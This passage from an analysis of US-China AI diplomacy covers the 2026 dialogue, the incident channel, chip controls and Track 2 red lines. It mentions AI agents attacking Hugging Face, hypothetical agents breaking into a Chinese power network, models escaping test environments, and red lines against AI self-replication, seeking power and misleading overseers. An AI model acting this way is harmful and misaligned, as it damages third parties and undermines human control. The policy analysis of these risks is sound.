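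In 2024, China used the chip controls mainly as a grievance, which Xi raised forcefully. In Lima he criticised America's "small yard, high fences" approach of guarding a few technologies very tightly, and named China's right to development as one of four red lines. After the January rule, *AI curbs show Biden's rejection of cooperation*, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, said that Washington was pushing AI in the opposite direction to what the two countries had agreed in Geneva. This exaggerated the agreement, but the newspaper did not call for an end to talks.

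Beijing's complaint could still use up a short meeting, and repeating it left Beijing room to ask for something later. The Americans also brought a complaint to Geneva, about Chinese misuse of AI, and they had ruled out negotiating over export controls beforehand. That was reasonable if the controls protected American security, but it meant asking China to discuss the dangers of a technology that Washington was trying to keep from it. Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". The nuclear promise was less open to that suspicion, because both countries made the same commitment and neither fell further behind in AI by making it.

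## The official AI talks of 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began talking about AI again, this time with economic officials in charge. By the end of November they had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the US government, Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The same negotiators now handled AI safety and trade, but there is little sign that the two governments exchanged concessions on one for concessions on the other.

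### The May agreement in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry announced no conditions or agenda.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who ran the trade negotiations with China, also became the American lead on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as wanting a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Analysts thought one worry was that criminals or terrorists might use AI to disrupt the global financial system, which would explain a finance minister's interest. Both governments can easily accept that aim because it restricts neither of them. But it does not address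 what they fear from each other, such as a state using a frontier model to break into its rival's networks.

Bessent gave Beijing reasons to be wary too. He said Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was why China was interested in guardrails. He also wanted to build American values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". This is an open bid for influence, and American officials object when China makes similar bids.

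When Reuters reported in July that Bessent would lead talks in September, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Each country explained the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness rather than a sign of concern about AI.

The Americans gave conflicting accounts of whether the presidents had discussed chips. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were "not a major topic". Trump said the subject "didn't come up" and then that it "did come up". During the visit Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200, each for up to 75,000 chips, or some 750,000 in all. The approvals are unlikely to have been given in exchange for AI talks, because Trump had announced the sales policy five months earlier. Beijing did not value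 them much, since it later held up large imports of the chip.

Fudan University's researchers called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI dialogue. Chip sales show how far Washington is willing to trade, but they are a poor test of whether it fears an AI catastrophe, because an official who feared one could have good reason to refuse to sell China chips for training more powerful models.

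### The August preconditions

In August the social media account Yuyuan Tantian, affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published what looked like preconditions for the talks. Under these, Washington would have to hold American AI developers to strict standards of safety, disclosure and auditing before any "substantive" negotiation. Washington could not dictate international guardrails alone, and negotiators would have to distinguish genuine security threats from "mere technological competition".

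The account made more specific complaints about Anthropic, accusing it of "distorted" development practices and citing alleged violations of user data, unauthorised transmissions to internet domains and covert monitoring. It described American-led controls as "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies". Most of these complaints concern privacy and market power, which have little to do with catastrophic risk, although data security falls under *anquan*.

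Chinese officials also worried that someone might use Anthropic's Mythos model to attack Chinese targets. Beijing repeatedly asked why Chinese businesses could not buy access to such models. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since a rival has good reason not to sell a model that could seriously damage Chinese networks.

Yuyuan Tantian is influential, but it cannot commit the government. MOFCOM took a softer line in September, when it offered to discuss distillation in the planned talks. A Chinese delegation came to New York later that month, even though Congress had not passed a law requiring the audits that the account wanted. The account's demands were therefore a bargaining position or a complaint, and Beijing did not enforce them as conditions.

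The request for audits was sensible. Many American safety advocates also want them, and in his September essay Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. But Beijing does not require Chinese developers to undergo audits for catastrophic risk, so the account was asking more of American companies than Beijing asks of Chinese ones.

The United States also wanted to discuss more than safety. Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington, alongside the risks of frontier models.

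### The first dialogue in New York

Officials made preliminary contacts in early September. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 gathering in North Carolina. Both countries also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies.

Bessent and Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the trade talks and covered AI in a single sentence at the end. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent told reporters the United States had proposed a system through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it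 would work.

American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation only 12 days before. The accusation evidently did not stop the two governments from meeting or Washington from proposing something that would require China's help.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its summary late on the last evening, and China's State Council published one the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the lines on AI from both:

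| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

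The two governments' accounts matched much more closely than they had after Lima in 2024, and officials had probably negotiated the wording line by line. The only clear disagreement is over what to call the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the two countries had agreed on "super intelligence", a label Trump had introduced because he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". Neither the State Council nor Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used the label.

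Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Under that definition, the American text would set up a channel only for accidents with such systems, while the Chinese text also covers a faulty chatbot. The White House plainly means all AI, so the difference should not matter in practice. But either Xi accepted a term that his officials then ignored, or the White House overstated what he had accepted. So even on a harmless point, one government's account of a meeting is weak evidence of what the other agreed to.

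As soon as the summit was over, Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing had agreed to exchange views with an administration that was unwilling to let the exchange lead to international rules.

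### What the incident channel lacks

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what the two would have to tell each other. The July attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents did little damage and hit an American company, so Washington might have decided not to report it under Bessent's proposal, which covers threats to national security. Chinese officials would surely have wanted to know that American agents could carry out such an attack.

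The governments have not announced who will staff the channel. Bessent worked on setting it up, but the Treasury, unlike the Commerce Department's CAISI, does not test AI models. At the same summit, the two countries promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI system caused an accident between the two navies, officials might not know which channel to use.

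Neither text requires either side to respond. This is a serious gap, because Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered before. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

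The governments will also depend on companies for information. OpenAI or DeepSeek would usually notice an accident with its own model first, and no federal law requires an American developer to report one to the government. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the lack of private-sector involvement was a key gap. Altman, Musk and other technology executives attended the state dinner for Xi, but neither government has announced a role for their companies in the channel.

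A government might not believe even a prompt and honest warning. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier, and an American official calls Beijing to explain that nobody ordered it. The Chinese official cannot tell from the call whether this is true, because someone covering up a deliberate attack would say the same. To be convincing, the American would have to hand over records of what the agents did. The company might well object, since the records would also show how its agents work.

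Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, sees more promise in the channel. He thinks it could become the first US-Chinese mechanism specifically for AI crises, and that it can work without strategic trust if both countries recognize that they are vulnerable. He recommends specifying contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures, so that officials can establish the facts and avoid miscalculating. The two governments should negotiate these details next, along with the evidence each would provide, because until they settle them they have mainly promised to build a channel.

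A channel also helps only after something has gone wrong. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly, "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Yuyuan Tantian had made a similar demand in August, but only of American companies.

### Safety and chips at one table

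China places the AI dialogue inside its trade talks with the United States. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said on 24 September that the New York meeting was the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The meeting was part of the eighth round of trade talks, which also covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the two countries' trade truce. In 2024, diplomats and White House national security staff had led the AI talks.

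This arrangement has advantages. As a vice-premier, He Lifeng outranks the ministries that the foreign ministry cannot direct. The trade negotiators also meet regularly because both presidents want results from them, whereas the Geneva talks never reached a second round.

The drawback is that the same officials now negotiate both AI safety and trade disputes. MOFCOM administers China's export controls and has spent years criticizing the American ones, while Bessent also has to sell American soybeans. Either man can ask for something in return when the other raises a danger, and a collapse of the trade talks could end the AI dialogue too. There is a precedent, since Beijing suspended arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

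The same officials can therefore raise both safety and chip access in the talks. But Bessent cannot grant chip access on his own, because the Commerce Department writes the licensing rules. By November he had publicly described differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's over chip restrictions, though he later played them down.

If the two governments were trading safety for chips, a step forward on one should tend to come with a concession on the other. The public record for 2026 shows no such pattern:

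| Date in 2026 | AI talks | Access to technology |
|---|---|---|
| May | Presidents agree to hold a dialogue | Reports that Washington has approved about ten buyers of the H200 |
| 8 September | Preparations for the first dialogue | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation |
| 20–26 September | First dialogue, then agreement on an incident channel | No chip concession announced |
| 16 October | Next exchange due in November | China proposes controls on 23 AI technologies |
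| 16 November | Presidents due to meet in three days | Washington moves to restrict Chinese use of chips abroad |
| 19 November | Understanding on humans in military decisions, according to Bessent | Chip dispute unresolved |

Public evidence suggests that the disputes over chips and AI safety are separate, although they involve the same negotiators. If the United States had been trading chips for Chinese cooperation, it would hardly have tightened its rules three days before a summit. China would also have had a good excuse to refuse in Shenzhen if its cooperation had depended on chips. The two governments could still have struck a private bargain, perhaps over tariffs, since the AI dialogue and the tariff deal came out of the same summit.

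The record also fits poorly with former Biden official Chris McGuire's view that Beijing treats safety talks as a route to American technology. For much of 2026, Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell. It may still have wanted better chips, or the machines to make its own, and Chinese commentators kept complaining about barriers. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) (roughly, "Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of AI worldwide") praised the new dialogue and argued that technology and trade barriers leave less room for cooperation, but did not make their removal a condition.

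### Bessent's speech and Beijing's statements

On 10 November Bessent set out the American approach in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But he warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, and said the American aim in trade was "to de-risk, not to decouple".

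Exchanging test methods would be more useful than another statement of principle, though it would not oblige any company to run a test. An American team could learn how Chinese assessors decide whether a model may launch, and a Chinese team could learn how CAISI tries to break through a model's safeguards. Each would also learn something about the other's weaknesses, so offering the exchange carries a slight risk.

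Six days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning took a different position when a reporter asked whether a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. Her answer appears in Zeng (2026), *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (roughly, "Foreign ministry: the two sides are in touch about the presidents' meeting"). She called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. On the summit, she said only that the two governments were in contact.

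Both governments speak of keeping humans in command of AI, and Xi had said in Washington that the two countries should together guard against its "misuse or malicious use". They disagree about whether they can do this while they are rivals. Bessent treats competition as normal and wants to cooperate on a few dangers despite it. Mao considers an American coalition that excludes China a failure of AI governance in itself. By her definition, Washington cannot fully cooperate on safety while it restricts technology, though she did not threaten the summit over this when she had an easy chance to.

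### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. It was their third meeting of the year. They were friendly in public but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Most of what is known about the military understanding comes from Bessent, who described it on the American television channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from that interview: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

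These versions promise different things. If a general orders an attack and sends 500 drones that then choose their own targets, the general's order would satisfy the third version, but the drones' decisions would violate the first because they are military decisions made without a human. Whether the attack violates the second depends on whether one drone strike counts as a major action. Bessent's words do not settle this case, which matters most because armed forces on both sides are working on autonomous drones.

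The Chinese version was broader still. Caixin reported in its headline on the meeting that Xi had said China and the United States should ensure that AI always remains under human control. A Chinese official could accept that statement without accepting any particular limit on weapons. Given the disagreement over "super intelligence", Beijing may not have agreed to Bessent's wording.

The understanding is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement because it also covers conventional weapons, but its wording is weaker. In Lima, the presidents agreed to maintain human "control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", which would include an officer who approves whatever the software recommends. McGuire's view that nuclear weapons are a special case will stand unless the two governments write down a limit that stops their armed forces from doing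 something they want to do.

One day after a summit, Bessent, who headed the American AI delegation, insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He may be right about the attacks, but an American lead would not stop hackers from using Chinese models. His remarks gave Chinese critics an unusually clear example of an American official citing safety as a reason to stay ahead of China, although he did not hide the strategic aim.

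### Results by the end of November

Washington kept up the pressure after the summit. On 24 November Caixin reported that the United States had added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies to its export control blacklist, and that one of them had links to Alibaba. Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and attributed weak Chinese demand for it to China's wish to build its own chips.

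The next AI exchange was running late. With six days left in November, Abiri still described it as due that month, so the presidents' hour of talks in Shenzhen had apparently not counted as the second round.

The talks gave the two governments their first regular meeting on AI since the Geneva channel lapsed, and a project they agreed on, the incident channel. These results are modest, but the governments reached them while accusing each other of theft and containment, after holding no AI talks in 2025. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The 2026 agreements fit that description, because none of them requires a company to delay a model or a government to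 open one to inspection.

By the standard of costly signals, the talks offer little evidence of whether either government is sincere, but they do count against the stronger forms of both accusations. If American safety talk were only a pretext for controls, Washington would have had little reason to propose an alert system, which invites Beijing to ask about American accidents. Beijing likewise would have had little reason to keep attending meetings that produced no chips if chips were all it wanted.

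Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If they let the truce lapse and their officials still meet to write rules for the incident channel, that will show that the AI dialogue can continue without the trade talks it is part of.

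## Unofficial dialogues and proposals for talks without trust

In 2025, when the two governments held no AI talks, American and Chinese scientists met in Shanghai and called for limits on AI that neither government had offered. Diplomats call this a Track 2 dialogue, a meeting of experts who do not speak for their governments. If some officials also take part, it is a Track 1.5 dialogue. The participants cannot make binding commitments, but they can find out which subjects the two countries could discuss despite distrusting each other.

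### The scientists' red lines

The best-known channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), run by the Safe AI Forum. The founders of IDAIS are Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

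| Meeting | Main proposals | Signatories included |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research | The four founders |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI should cross | Geoffrey Hinton; former vice foreign minister Fu Ying; the head of Z.AI |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, and research on verifying safety claims | Researchers from Anthropic and Z.AI |
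| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, and an international body to coordinate red lines | An Anthropic researcher; a co-founder of StepFun |
| London, 2026 | Joint action to stop the spread of AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons | The four founders |

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the most specific. Its signatories want no AI system to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", seek undue power, give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about these dangers.

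To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted governments to register the largest training runs. An international audit would decide whether each country's rules were good enough for its companies to sell AI abroad. The Chinese and American signatories were therefore asking their own governments to accept foreign scrutiny that neither has ever offered. That is good evidence that they were not just repeating official positions.

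They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The first meeting had already asked this of developers, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). A company that did so would be sending a costly signal, but signing the request required no spending. The head of Z.AI signed it, and his company has not announced such a budget.

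### What reached governments

IDAIS has had more visible access to officials in Beijing than in Washington. After the 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reported that they met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting, and that Hinton discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in private. IDAIS describes no similar meeting with the American government. British officials were among the 24 signatories of the red lines, according to AI Safety in China.

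Some of the scientists' ideas later appeared in Chinese documents. Six months after the Beijing meeting, the standards committee TC260 warned that AI might copy itself, acquire resources and help people make weapons. Its drafters may have taken this from the scientists' red lines or from the same research the scientists had read. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a closer link to the scientists. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement in 2024, and the laboratory helped to host the 2025 meeting and published its own red lines that month.

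Chinese leaders also hear these arguments from their own experts. In the summer of 2025, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of an AI that improves itself. So it is hard to say how much difference the foreign scientists made.

The London declaration comes closest to what the two governments have since agreed to discuss. Its signatories expected that within a year people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that now require a state. Bessent already wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, so the scientists did not have to persuade Washington of that danger.

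### The Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University focuses on AI and national security. In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman (2026) draw on seven years in such talks and describe shared concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. Both worked in the Obama White House, so they know what officials need from outside experts. Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing red lines, founded the Tsinghua centre that partners with Brookings.

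*AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), by Xiao Qian, who works at that centre, gives the fullest account of what Track 2 groups discuss. The subjects include loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks, the meaning of technical terms and ways to build confidence. Xiao has found that many experts on both sides have similar worries whatever their politics. People who attend such meetings for years are probably more worried about AI than most of their colleagues, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their governments think.

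Agreeing on terms could prevent the kind of quarrel that the word *anquan* causes. Both governments also use the phrase "human control." An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal in July 2026 appeared to give it a wide meaning that includes preserving human judgment and power, according to DigiChina. An American engineer who uses the phrase is more likely to mean that people can stop or correct a system. Experts can discover such a difference without much harm, but negotiators who discover it after a summit may accuse each other of bad faith.

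These talks have left less of a public record than IDAIS, which makes their influence harder to judge, including on the 2024 nuclear statement.

### What each side suspects

McGuire, the former Biden official, believes that Beijing sees dialogue on AI safety as a way to get technology. Americans who share that view have more reason to worry about unofficial talks, because company researchers attend them. An Anthropic researcher signed the Venice statement with Tang Jie of Z.AI, and the Shanghai statement with a co-founder of StepFun. In September 2026, American security agencies accused both Chinese companies of distilling American models. There is no evidence that anyone passed on secrets at these meetings, and a statement about red lines does not reveal any.

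Americans can also doubt how independent the Chinese participants are. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and another signatory in Shanghai directs an institute at a think tank under China's industry ministry. Such people may not be able to stray far from official policy. But they are also the participants Chinese officials are most likely to listen to, so excluding them would make a dialogue less useful.

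Chinese suspicions resemble an older distrust of arms control. McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Someone who accepts that history will expect an American proposal for limits on AI to leave China weaker.

Some American arguments for dialogue would strengthen this suspicion. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former officials valued talks even without an agreement, because Washington would learn how Chinese AI was developing. One of them, Jeannette Chu, had been the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing. She asked whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit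 it".

Her argument makes sense as a reply to Americans who think talking is a favour to Beijing. But a Chinese security official who read it would want his country's experts to say as little as possible. The information is most useful to both governments when it concerns dangers they share, such as how a model escaped from a test environment.

### Where the two countries' documents agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for suitable subjects for talks by comparing 30 Chinese and 14 American documents on AI, including regulations, technical standards and company reports. They collected the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages, and sorted 430 relevant passages by risk and by method of governance. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject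 and resolved differences between their judgments by discussion.

| Agreement | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
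| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; trial projects; controls on data and computing power |

The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each government tells its own people. Their results are more useful for judging sincerity than a comparison of United Nations speeches, because a government that mentioned dangerous AI only to impress foreigners would have little reason to address the danger in a domestic standard.

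However, strong agreement is limited to fairly easy subjects. Almost any government or company wants reliable software, and consulting experts commits nobody to following their advice. The two countries often mean different things by dangerous capabilities. A Chinese government think tank tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, but put this in the same category as gambling and pornography. The test measured whether a model produces forbidden text. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet.

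US and Chinese officials could also truthfully say they favour registering powerful AI while having different models in mind. Biden's order required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, while China registers services that could influence public opinion.

The study is also dated. Of its 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues expect some continuity between administrations, and their main recommendation is still relevant. They advised the two governments to discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors, and Bessent raised the issue of non-state actors a year later. They suggested leaving product safety to standards bodies, and newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI, to Track 2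 groups.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Agreeing on a subject does not make it safe to work on together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask four questions about any joint project:

- Would it make the most advanced AI more capable?
- Would it help the rival catch up or get ahead?
- Would it expose sensitive information?
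- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a way into shared software?

Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model does well on the first two. Suppose the two governments agree to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations. A company says it stayed below that threshold, using 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second but might average 40% of that in training, or about 4 × 10¹⁴. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the threshold.

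An inspector who can confirm the number of chips and the dates can check the company's claim without seeing the model, its training data or the methods used to build it. Research on improving this check would therefore not help a rival build a stronger model. It could still expose sensitive information, because an inspector in a data centre would see what equipment the company has and how it guards the building. A rival might also hide a flaw in a jointly designed checking tool in order to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

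Research on bringing out a model's full abilities is much harder to share. A tester checking whether a model could help make a weapon has to get the best possible answer from it, since a criminal might do the same. One simple method is to tell the model to think step by step. In 2022, researchers in Tokyo and at Google found that this instruction raised an OpenAI model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from about 18% to 79%. Developers later built the idea into their reasoning models.

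If an American laboratory discovered a method that greatly improved AI models' performance and shared it for safety testing, a Chinese laboratory could immediately use it to improve its products. Sharing the method would still help safety, because testers without it would underestimate the danger. But an American official could refuse to share it for competitive reasons, without any hidden motive, and so could a Chinese official in the opposite position.

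Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas and think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on joint evaluations or shared infrastructure such as computing clusters. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. The researchers suggest, among other things, a common definition of an AI incident, which the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on still lacks. They warn that states and companies use standards to favour themselves, though the most influential standards bodies still work well.

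The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if nobody could fire a Soviet missile without permission.

### Pressure or concessions

McGuire proposes combining narrow talks with "maximum pressure". The US would discuss only safety, not export controls, and would close every gap in those controls. In May 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind in AI and that tighter controls could increase this to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then feel threatened enough by American AI to accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on America's. He also expects that fear of being caught would make China comply.

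McGuire has some reason to think pressure could work, since he expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. But the gap between the two countries' models has been narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on test scores in October, compared with 9% in May, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Test scores do not convert neatly into a lead measured in months, and McGuire would answer that Washington never closed the gaps in its controls. Even so, the American lead would have to start growing again before his plan could produce any agreement.

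It also requires Washington to accept limits when it least needs to. If US companies were two years ahead, the president would face strong pressure at home to keep going. If Beijing expected that, it would have more reason to catch up by any means than to negotiate.

The opposite strategy is to loosen the controls in the hope of Chinese cooperation. McGuire describes this as letting China catch up and then hoping it behaves well, which is the weakest form of the idea. A more careful version would exchange particular chips for particular acts, such as published safety tests, and stop the sales if the tests stopped. Washington did not try this with Nvidia's H200, because it asked for money rather than safety measures. The H200 sales showed that Beijing may turn down American chips even when it can have them, so offering chips might now win less cooperation than it would have in 2023.

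### Relying on shared vulnerability

A third approach, like Sun Chenghao's case for incident alerts, requires only that both governments know they are vulnerable, not that they trust each other or make concessions. Xiao explains that they might be vulnerable because, as AI systems become harder to understand, a government may mistake another country's malfunction for an attack. Both countries then have equal reason to communicate about the malfunction.

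American experts made similar suggestions at a Brookings event in October 2026. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would first share limited information about incidents, including some that are already public, and share more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted specialists to compare ways of testing for loss of control and building test environments that models cannot escape. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. He preferred standards and guidelines, China Daily reported.

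None of these proposals would slow AI down. Sheehan hoped for something between cooperation and "unbridled competition". People who think AI is close to escaping control will find that inadequate.

### The hotline of 1963 and the unanswered calls of 1999

The favorite precedent among supporters of an incident channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach the White House in readable form. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. It carried written messages by teleprinter, and operators tested it around the clock by exchanging harmless texts, including passages of literature.

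The United States and China set up a direct telephone link between their presidents in 1998, but it did not help after the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people. Washington said it had used a faulty map, but its calls went unanswered, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for about a week.

McGuire uses the first case to support pressure, but it fits his argument badly. By his own account, nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban crisis. Yet the American lead in nuclear weapons had been larger earlier, at more than ten to one in 1955 and about seven to one in 1963. If a large lead were enough to make a rival agree, Moscow should have agreed sooner. The difference by 1963 was that the crisis had badly frightened both leaders. McGuire does not want to wait for an AI disaster, and rightly calls that a gamble. Sheehan's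 technical exchanges might create some of the same fear more safely, by helping Chinese laboratories find dangerous behaviour in their own models.

Jiang Zemin would not take a call from Washington in 1999, despite American power. That power may have made things worse, because many Chinese people could not believe that such an advanced air force had hit their embassy by mistake. An AI accident would raise the same doubt if the country responsible was far ahead in AI.

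These cases also don't suggest that concessions such as access to markets or chips secure communication in a crisis, though they may achieve other things. Washington got the hotline in 1963 while keeping its embargo on strategic technology for the Soviet bloc. In the spring of 1999, it was negotiating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which Beijing badly wanted, but Beijing still didn't answer its calls.

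Shared vulnerability explains the hotline well, since either country could have destroyed the other through a misunderstanding. Its absence helps explain the silence in 1999, when only China had been hurt and its leaders had reason to show the public their anger. An AI agent that escaped from an American company and damaged a Chinese bank would put Beijing in the same position. Sun's condition, that both countries feel vulnerable, might therefore hold in general but not during a particular crisis.

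The design of the channel could reduce this problem. A written alert arrives whether or not a leader wants to talk, and technical staff can read it without appearing to forgive anyone. Staff who exchanged messages every week would also find silence more awkward. Chan's public incidents could provide material for these routine messages, much as the literary passages did on the hotline. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that the two governments need a habit of talking. The former officials' case for dialogue also supports regular exchanges, which would tell each government something about the other's AI even if no crisis came.

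### Hostile descriptions and public support

Any of these approaches may require a politician to defend cooperation with a country they have denounced. Ghosn and Bayram (2025), in *The cost of dehumanization*, tested how Americans react to this, using Iran as the adversary. They recruited 1,000 people through the polling company YouGov in late 2018 and analysed 908 responses. All participants read that military and intelligence chiefs thought the United States had to cooperate with Iran to defeat ISIS. They then read about a fictional senator who had opposed this but changed his mind after a security briefing.

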